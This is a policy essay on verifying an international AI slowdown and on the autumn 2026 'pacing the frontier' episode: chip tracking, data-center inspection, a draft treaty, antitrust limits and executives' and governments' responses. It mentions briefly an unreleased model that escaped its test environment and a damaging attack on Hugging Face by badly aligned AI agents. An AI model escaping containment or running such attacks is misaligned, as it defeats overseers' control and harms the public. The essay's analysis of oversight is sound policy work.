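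Inspectors can visit a site and compare serial numbers with the records. Governments already do this, but it takes a lot of labor, and inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme included a staged inspection. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want accredited private auditors to do much of the checking. They say the same methods could later help monitor an international agreement.

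### Finding and inspecting data centers

Satellites can usually find a data center that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the permitted size fell, the search for hidden sites would be the first part of an agreement to fail. They caution that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also do not rule out that a government actively hiding a site could conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the upper end would be difficult.

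Whether this is good enough depends on the training limit. Suppose each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic. A site would then need the following time to reach the strictest and loosest limits:

| Size of site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 10,000 chips | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 chips | 3 hours | 4 months |

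Under a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the data centers that matter most are large enough for satellites to find. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require inspectors to account for much smaller ones, so the strictest agreement would also be the hardest to check.

Inspectors at a known data center need to learn what the chips are doing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), physical inspection is ready now, but the most demanding audits, which combine surprise visits with continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

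Engineers are working on a way to check what a data center is doing without reading all of its data. The operator declares which jobs it is running. A device on the cable connecting the data center to the outside world records a digital fingerprint of all data passing through. Inspectors can later ask the operator to show that the declared jobs match the fingerprints. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a version in which neither country has to trust the other's chips.

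In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Naci Cankaya reports that researchers in the field mostly agree on a first workable design. It would use devices that engineers can add to existing data centers, plus a small separate cluster to check the declared work. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo describes a pilot it is building on a single rack of Nvidia chips. The startup Lucid Computing is running tests in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks.

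These projects are far from being able to monitor a data center with 100,000 chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford, estimates that countries could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. The Institute for Progress wants the US government to speed this up by running a research consortium with industry and helping to build one fully verifiable data center.

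### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

Some methods need no new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's AI companies. They could read internal messages, code and records of computer use, question employees, and walk through the data centers, but not change anything. Companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes. With this access, inspectors could check compliance with rules that can't be verified by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research without human supervision.

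This could start soon if both governments wanted it, but neither has agreed to anything like it. Inspectors would also see only the companies and sites they knew about, so someone would still have to look for hidden ones.

Whistleblowers, spies and interviews with staff could help with that search. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes these three among six "layers" of checking. The other three are security features built into chips, devices that intercept data traveling between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues think the methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The technical methods could eventually be more precise, but they need substantial research before anyone should rely on them.

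Several mediocre methods of detecting violations can work well together. If each of the six had a 20% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, their combined chance would be 74%, and at 50% each it would be 98%. For the three that rely on people, the combined chances would be 49% and 88%, respectively. These figures are too optimistic if the methods fail together, as they might in a country that can frighten both whistleblowers and the employees whom inspectors interview. The Soviet Union kept the full size of its biological weapons program secret for years, even though the program had dozens of sites.

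### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They want to stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people continue to use existing AI. Their main limits are:

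- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** nobody may train a model.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP:** developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- **Below 10²² FLOP:** developers need no approval.
- **More than 16 H100s, or the equivalent:** owners must keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The ban on large training runs is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the maximum. By the earlier calculation, 16 chips would have to run continuously for about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which helps explain the 16-chip limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls the draft an example of such an agreement, and negotiators could choose different numbers.

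The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and be the first members of its Executive Council. Coalition inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and later rely more on tamper-resistant controls built into them. The two countries' intelligence services would also do their own checks, because neither country would trust the other or an international body to do all the checking.

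The draft also bans research that would make advanced AI cheaper to train or harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

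If a country broke the rules, or a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then disrupt the project by "other means at their disposal", a phrase broad enough to include sabotage and military force.

Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would have large drawbacks. People would lose benefits that better AI might have brought, and AI companies and financial markets would lose money. Inspections might leak secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers. The United States would also give up its lead. It has about seven times as much computing power as China, but that advantage would be worth much less if neither country could train a model above the same limit. Someone who accepts the competition argument may see losing the lead as reason enough to reject the treaty. Scher and colleagues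 are willing to give it up because they think the race would probably end in extinction.

They also concede that the political will does not exist, and suggest building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with measures that increase transparency and confidence. Even these first steps will be slow. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced a new AI safety dialogue with the United States as a formal result of a summit, while Washington had issued no matching statement. It warns that overlapping agencies may hold up the talks before the two sides reach the question of access.

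### Would better training methods defeat the limits?

Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 after two years and about 15 after eight. A single discovery can also equal about two years of ordinary progress and come with little warning. Limits on computing power would therefore have to keep getting stricter, until inspectors were looking for machines that could fit in an ordinary office.

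The draft would ban the research that produces these savings. That might work for a while, especially if nobody could test new ideas on large numbers of chips. But research is the hardest activity to check, because much of it needs only a few people and modest computers. Few people are qualified to do it, which makes a ban easier to enforce, but that may matter less now that AI systems do a growing share of the work. Those systems also need chips, though, which inspectors could monitor.

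This objection is much stronger against a decades-long halt than against a two-year slowdown. In the example, the site would still need about 11,000 chips when the slowdown ended, just above the smallest size that satellites can usually find. People who want a short delay can therefore accept that limits on computing will not last.

### What could a hidden project gain?

A country that kept developing AI after its rivals stopped might gain the lead, and if that lead were decisive, discovering the violation later would not help. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments might one day have to choose between the risk that a rival has a secret project and the risk of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

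One reply is that the project would be small compared with the AI companies operating legally. The roughly one million missing chips are about 5% of the world total, and one government is unlikely to have them all in one place. But a project with that many chips could still train a very powerful model, so this reply is weaker if everyone else has stopped than if they have only slowed down.

The chance of getting caught should also deter some cheating. If six independent methods together had a 74% chance of catching a violation, cheating would be worthwhile only if the benefit of success were almost three times the harm from punishment. If the chance of detection were 98%, the benefit would have to be about 50 times the harm. A government that expected permanent world domination might cheat even then, but probably not if it doubted that a few months of secret work would bring a decisive advantage.

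### Could anyone punish the United States or China?

The calculation assumes that a violator has something to lose. Most countries do, because they can't make advanced chips and would suffer from trade sanctions. The United States and China would be much harder to punish. An attack on either country's data centers could start a nuclear war, which might be as bad as the disaster the agreement was meant to prevent.

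Supporters reply that a race could also lead to war, since each side would have a reason to sabotage or attack the other's most advanced projects. AI Frontiers adds that either country could slow the other by disrupting the chip supply chain. That would be less dangerous than an airstrike, but the victim could still retaliate.

If a great power cheated, the more realistic punishment would be for its rival to resume full-speed development. This requires no world police force, and a country that prefers mutual restraint to a race would want to avoid it. But the threat deters cheating only if the rival would still have time to catch up, so detecting cheating early matters more than punishing it severely.

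### Secrets and abuse of power

An inspector who can check a company's research can probably learn from it. This would especially hurt the United States, because American companies have more secrets worth taking. AI Frontiers replies that Chinese spies can already steal much of what inspectors would see. That is probably true of many research ideas, since employees change jobs and companies are bad at keeping secrets. But the argument is less persuasive to anyone who thinks better security could protect the American lead, because allowing inspections would mean giving up that chance. Checking digital fingerprints of the data instead of the data itself would be a better answer, but the methods for doing this aren't ready.

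The countries could reduce the damage by starting with rules that require them to reveal less, such as limits on the size of data centers, and then allowing closer inspection as the technology improved. But the first rules would barely cover automated research, which worries many people in the industry most.

People who fear tyranny object to the new powers the draft would give governments to track researchers and decide who may own a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of chips. Its Executive Council would make rules for much of the world but begin with just two members, one of them a dictatorship. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council could respond quickly, and that uncontrolled development is a greater threat to freedom because whoever controlled the first obedient superintelligence might be impossible to remove.

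That is a reasonable comparison if superintelligence is close. If it isn't, the treaty would create a dangerous institution to prevent something that was not about to happen. Negotiators could make abuse less likely by limiting inspections to large collections of chips and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, as Baker and colleagues recommend. They could also give the powers an end date, so that they would lapse unless governments renewed them. The Chinese government could still use the treaty as an excuse to watch its own scientists more closely, though it could do that without a treaty.

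### What AI companies and their employees asked for

Some people building AI want these tools to exist. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. They said Anthropic expected to do so if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree in advance on what would start and end the pause and who would settle disputes.

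Favaro and Clark were pessimistic about checking compliance. They wrote that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that countries took decades to build the inspections and trust behind earlier arms treaties. They thought one company could pause immediately, but that doing so would mostly change who was ahead.

The reaction to the statement shows how critics can apply the doomer label even to a conditional proposal. The Internet Governance Project (2026) presented the statement as a revival of the 2023 call for a pause. It said most "AI doomers" had retreated from predicting extinction to predicting the end of all jobs, and noted that unemployment was only 4.3%. The unemployment figure is a fair reply to someone who expected mass unemployment by 2026, but it has no bearing on whether developers could verify a pause.

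On 28 July, a week after news of the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

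A copy of the list from that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees provided 533, OpenAI employees 330 and Google employees 191. The total later passed 1,300. By one estimate that Mowshowitz quotes, almost 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Senior leaders signed too, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but most employees of these companies did not.

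Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition. Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, and OpenAI had helped with the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording was too soft. He objected that a phrase like "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or human extinction, so people could sign without saying which they feared. Mowshowitz agreed that the text was ambiguous but thought that was worth accepting to get so many signatures.

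The petition assumes that the tools for a slowdown still need to be invented. AI Frontiers replied a week later that human inspectors would be enough to begin with. Both could be right, because inspectors need no new technology, but governments must be willing to let them in. Better tools might make governments more willing by reducing how much they have to reveal.

### Why the companies cannot simply agree among themselves

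A voluntary agreement between the leading American companies may be illegal, though it looks like an easier first step than a treaty. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce. Courts could see an agreement to delay better AI models as that kind of limit. Companies that break this law face heavy fines, their executives can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

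Good intentions are a weak defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to shoddy and unsafe structures, but the court said the law does not let an industry decide for itself that competition is bad for the public.

Antitrust regulators are suspicious of such agreements for good reason. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a shared problem, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies that agreed to slow down could likewise save money on research while claiming to protect the public.

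The legal risk depends on the form of cooperation. Companies may jointly ask the government for regulation, as the petition did, and each may decide on its own to slow down. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate a pause when a model fails. Such a narrow pause, with independent testers setting the standard, would be easier to defend than a general agreement to release fewer models, but it would still involve competitors promising each other to stop work.

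Congress could solve the problem by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law. It could also pass a rule that slowed every company equally, so that companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal. The Justice Department could act more quickly by announcing that it did not intend to challenge a particular agreement, but customers and state governments could still sue.

In a statement posted on the New York State Assembly (2026) website in early September, state lawmakers called on the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it. They said AI was moving faster than governments could act. But the lawmakers could not exempt the companies from federal antitrust law, so the quick private agreement they wanted would probably have needed the federal government's help.

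## What happened when AI companies asked to slow down in September 2026?

In the same month as the New York lawmakers' appeal, leaders of four of the main American developers said publicly that AI development should slow down. Within two days, President Trump had called the fears behind their request a hoax, and China's commerce ministry had called it a bid for American dominance. By early December, the companies had promised audits and the American and Chinese governments had a hotline for AI incidents, but there was still no common limit on the pace of development.

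### A resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the post with a count of 172 million views.

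Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Giving up those shares makes his warning more credible. He still owned OpenAI shares, but he had criticized that company just as harshly.

Coxon was milder in the interview than in the post. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually lead it to do so. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" inside the company about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. His account is evidence that the competition argument influences people who build AI as well as politicians, though it comes from one employee who had worked at the company for four months. Coxon thought the word "doom" was "kind of silly".

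Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon, a former employee, was correct, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's managers therefore had to respond to a warning that a senior current employee had endorsed.

By August, OpenAI had already paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) cites an 11 September Bloomberg report that Altman had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers.

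### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his essay the next morning, a Saturday. He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. Since roughly the summer, AI had been improving much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents that was just as badly aligned could do catastrophic damage.

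His plan had three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks.
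2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

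Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The evaluators alone would not slow anything down, but they could tell one company whether another was keeping a promise to slow down.

Amodei still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when an open letter asked for one. His reason was the limits of the models of that period, not China. They couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so he thought researchers would have had little use for the extra time. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, Amodei wrote, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

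That answer is good for alignment research but less convincing for other work that takes time. Governments could have used a pause in 2023 to start developing ways to check compliance with an agreement, and those methods still weren't ready when the companies asked for a slowdown three years later.

The essay also contains a version of the competition argument. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because if they slowed any further, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He therefore asked the US government to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centers abroad.

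If the American lead is six months, then by Amodei's rule American companies can give up a total of six months of progress before China catches up. If stricter chip controls extended the lead to a year, they could give up a year. Amodei sees the controls as a way to make a longer slowdown safe, but from Beijing they look like an attempt to keep China behind.

### What the other executives endorsed

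*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that replies to Dario Amodei's essay came within nine hours. At 11 a.m., Elon Musk quoted the essay and wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Altman also said the subject had dominated recent discussions at OpenAI. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", but that the details needed working out.

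These statements were vaguer than the headlines about them. Altman endorsed pacing in general, and Hassabis endorsed a direction. Musk's three words could apply to the whole essay, including the chip controls, or only to its main idea. None of the three named a speed or a date, or promised to slow down even if the others didn't. Altman did say that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

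Berkowitz suggests that the executives may have seen restraint as their only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. The midterm elections were 51 days away. Members of Congress were begging Speaker Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Sanders was pushing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI.

David Sacks spent that day promoting the argument that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Late that night, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that the request was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

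The dare was a poor test of sincerity. A company that was lying would refuse to slow down alone, but one that truly wanted everyone to slow down would also have a reason to refuse, like a player in a stag hunt. If both companies had accepted, they would also have done what Sacks said would help America's adversaries.

But his suspicion had some basis. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player would like the other to slow down, so a company that intended to race would have good reason to praise restraint. It could also promise to slow down if everyone else did, expecting that some competitor would refuse and it would never have to keep the promise.

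### Trump calls it a hoax

Trump had already dismissed the idea of a slowdown while he was in Ireland on 13 September. The next day, in a series of posts on Truth Social, he called fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax and part of a "sick conspiracy", and grouped it with climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He argued that a slowdown would waste America's lead over China. In a sentence Basu quotes, he said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

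He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". It is a fair question, but Trump's answer conflicts with that of Sacks, who suspected the companies of wanting rules that would make them richer. If the rules would bankrupt the companies instead, they must have some other motive, and they may believe what they are saying.

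In the same post, Trump claimed that Xi had just promised to leave AI development in China unobstructed. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, notes that Trump did not say where Xi had said this. Such a promise would be odd coming from Xi, who in July had called on countries to keep refining their measures against loss of control. Vice President Vance and Speaker Johnson backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

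Trump's posts object both that the danger is a hoax and that China would gain from an American slowdown, and these objections need separate answers. If the danger is a hoax, there is no reason to slow down, even if China would do the same. But if it is real, the natural question is whether China would slow down too. Trump's accusation of a hoax made that question seem unnecessary, much as the "doomer" label does.

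### Beijing calls it hegemony

China's commerce ministry responded the same Monday, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). As Stan points out, the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal essay as White House policy, even though the White House was attacking the essay that day.

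The Global Times gathered three Chinese researchers who complained more specifically that Amodei wanted to cooperate with China and contain it at the same time. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation but also wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models. He added that Amodei openly hopes to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on robots and other embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen, said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization.

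The researchers are right about what Amodei proposed. He could reply that containment comes first because cooperation may fail, and that a democracy with a longer lead has time to wait for an agreement. But China would be negotiating a slowdown with a country that was trying to be further ahead of it when the slowdown ended. The Soviet Union raised a similar objection to the Baruch Plan in 1946.

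Their complaint was about the terms, so it doesn't show whether Beijing would accept a slowdown that treated both countries alike. Nobody had made a fairer offer. Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China shared the American executives' second thoughts, so such an offer might also have failed.

Some Americans also thought the plan was too hostile to China. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Alex Shultz wrote that Amodei "swears he's not agitating for an AI Cold War" while doing exactly that (Shultz, 2026). Elliot Leavy had called the same plan a gift to China. Mok thought the week's events were as much about competition between the US and China and the impasse in Washington as about how little even the best experts understand AI.

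### From the hotline to "joint guardrails"

Xi came to the United States for a state visit in late September. The two governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the White House encouraged further cooperation. Amodei later applauded both steps. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, as similar links between Washington and Moscow were meant to do with nuclear weapons, but it would not slow AI development.

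On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business. The accord has four layers, as described in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026):

- **Controls** on frontier models within each company.
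- **Internal monitoring** of whether those controls work.
- **Independent audits** by people outside the company.
- **Oversight by the company's board.**

The accord is voluntary, though its supporters call it "morally binding", and it leaves room for later federal legislation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

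None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, so the accord is a set of safety rules rather than a slowdown. It still brought the White House closer to Amodei's position than Trump's posts had suggested two weeks earlier, because outside auditors could one day help verify a slowdown. Their usefulness would depend largely on how much the companies let them see. An auditor who reads a finished report once a year would learn far less than an evaluator who can look through the company's systems every day.

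Days after signing the accord, Trump rejected the idea of joint safety work with China. In November, after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Qiushi published its essay on the danger of an intelligence explosion that month, so the subject had become easier to discuss in both capitals. But "joint guardrails" could mean anything from wider use of the hotline to limits on training, and only some kind of limit would address the worry that one country will slow down while the other continues.

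On 3 December the White House announced dates for the accord. According to Reuters, the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they might use, which is awkward but may simply reflect a hurry to begin.

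The results match Amodei's three steps unevenly:

| What Amodei proposed | Where it stood in early December |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic had begun working with them; six companies had promised outside audits |
| Common standards and limits on pace among democracies | Minimum standards for internal controls due in January; no common limit on pace |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | A hotline, and Trump's statement about "joint guardrails" |

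### Has any company slowed down?

OpenAI's pause in August came before any of the public endorsements. Its effect is hard to see from outside. GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index in October, but a company can release a model long after training it, so a pause in training may not affect its products for months.

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay, in which he said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and was not a response to a security incident. He said he would extend it if the work was not good enough by January.

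*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about 45% of the 93-day gap that Raschka measured in December. The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic's researchers can keep developing new methods while they wait. Outsiders can't tell whether the company would have been ready to start in November anyway, though embedded evaluators might be able to.

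Even so, the delay is the best evidence that at least one of the executives meant some of what he said in September, because Anthropic put itself at a disadvantage without a promise that its competitors would also delay.

Amodei also announced a rule about recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and a small first step. He thinks the law should initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

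The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, but he now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

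By the same arithmetic, six of the longer waits, at 60 to 90 days each, would add 360 to 540 days, or roughly a year to a year and a half. Amodei said in September that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The rule he wants for everyone might therefore be enough, but the one he adopted for his own company would add less than three months. Both totals assume that progress stops during the waits, which is too generous because a company could continue its research with older models.

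Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do. People who share his fears about AI disagree about this. Scott Alexander has argued against the proposal to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have criticized Alexander's argument. Their disagreement is partly about the competition argument as it applies to companies.

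In his second essay, Amodei also proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. It would limit both AI self-improvement and the general pace of progress, and states could still pass stricter rules in most areas. He argued that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with this argument about China, but thinks that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and that even its best practices are badly inadequate.

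Altman published his own proposal on the same day. He wants to limit how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, and the limit could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable. He also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Altman's limit would apply to how capable AI becomes and Amodei's waiting period to how it is developed, so a company could comply with either while breaking the other. The two executives would have to settle what they meant by pacing before they could agree on it. The Information reports in *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and it expects OpenAI to find it very hard to get every frontier developer to accept one.

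*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that by 7 December Amodei was saying he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. He also warned against an American delay without such a freeze. A week earlier he had called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". The two positions are consistent if he doubts that China would join or that anyone could verify the freeze. But other governments can work towards meeting a condition, which they could not do if he had simply refused.

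### Did the episode prove the competition argument right?

The fifth step of the argument is that no agreement to slow down together would hold. Someone who believes this could point out that conditions for an agreement were unusually good in September. The leaders of competing companies agreed in public within a day, voters were worried, an election was near, and a recent incident had shown what AI agents could do. Yet nearly three months later there was no common limit on pace. Amodei thought 60 days was the right minimum wait but adopted 14, as one would expect of a company that doesn't trust its competitors to follow. An agreement with China looks even harder to reach than one among four American companies.

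The governments' reactions support this reading too. Trump thought a slowdown would help China, and Beijing thought the proposal would help the United States. When each side assumes a proposal for restraint would help the other, even a sincere offer may do little to build trust.

The other reading is that politics prevented an agreement, so nobody found out whether one would hold. Neither government offered the other a mutual slowdown in September, so neither had a chance to refuse one or cheat on it. Trump's main objection was that the danger was a hoax, which has nothing to do with whether China keeps its promises. The commerce ministry attacked American hegemony, and the researchers in the Global Times attacked the chip controls. By November both governments were at least willing to talk about guardrails, although no change in chips or satellites had made an agreement easier to verify.

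This second reading explains more of what happened, but it does little to help a company deciding how fast to go. Hassabis would lose the same customers by slowing down whether an agreement had failed because China cheated or because Trump never asked for one. The competition argument still described the choice facing a single company in late 2026 fairly well.

The argument that a slowdown is impossible because there is no agreement is much weaker when a president makes it, because he has some power to change that. Amodei couldn't grant an exemption from antitrust law, pass a rule for every American company or negotiate with Xi. Trump could ask Congress for the exemption and the rule, and he had already met Xi twice.

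The United States could properly test the fifth step by offering to limit both countries' training under the same rules, with inspections and with the chip controls open to negotiation. If Beijing refused, or accepted and cheated, that would be far stronger evidence for the fifth step than anything that happened in the autumn of 2026.
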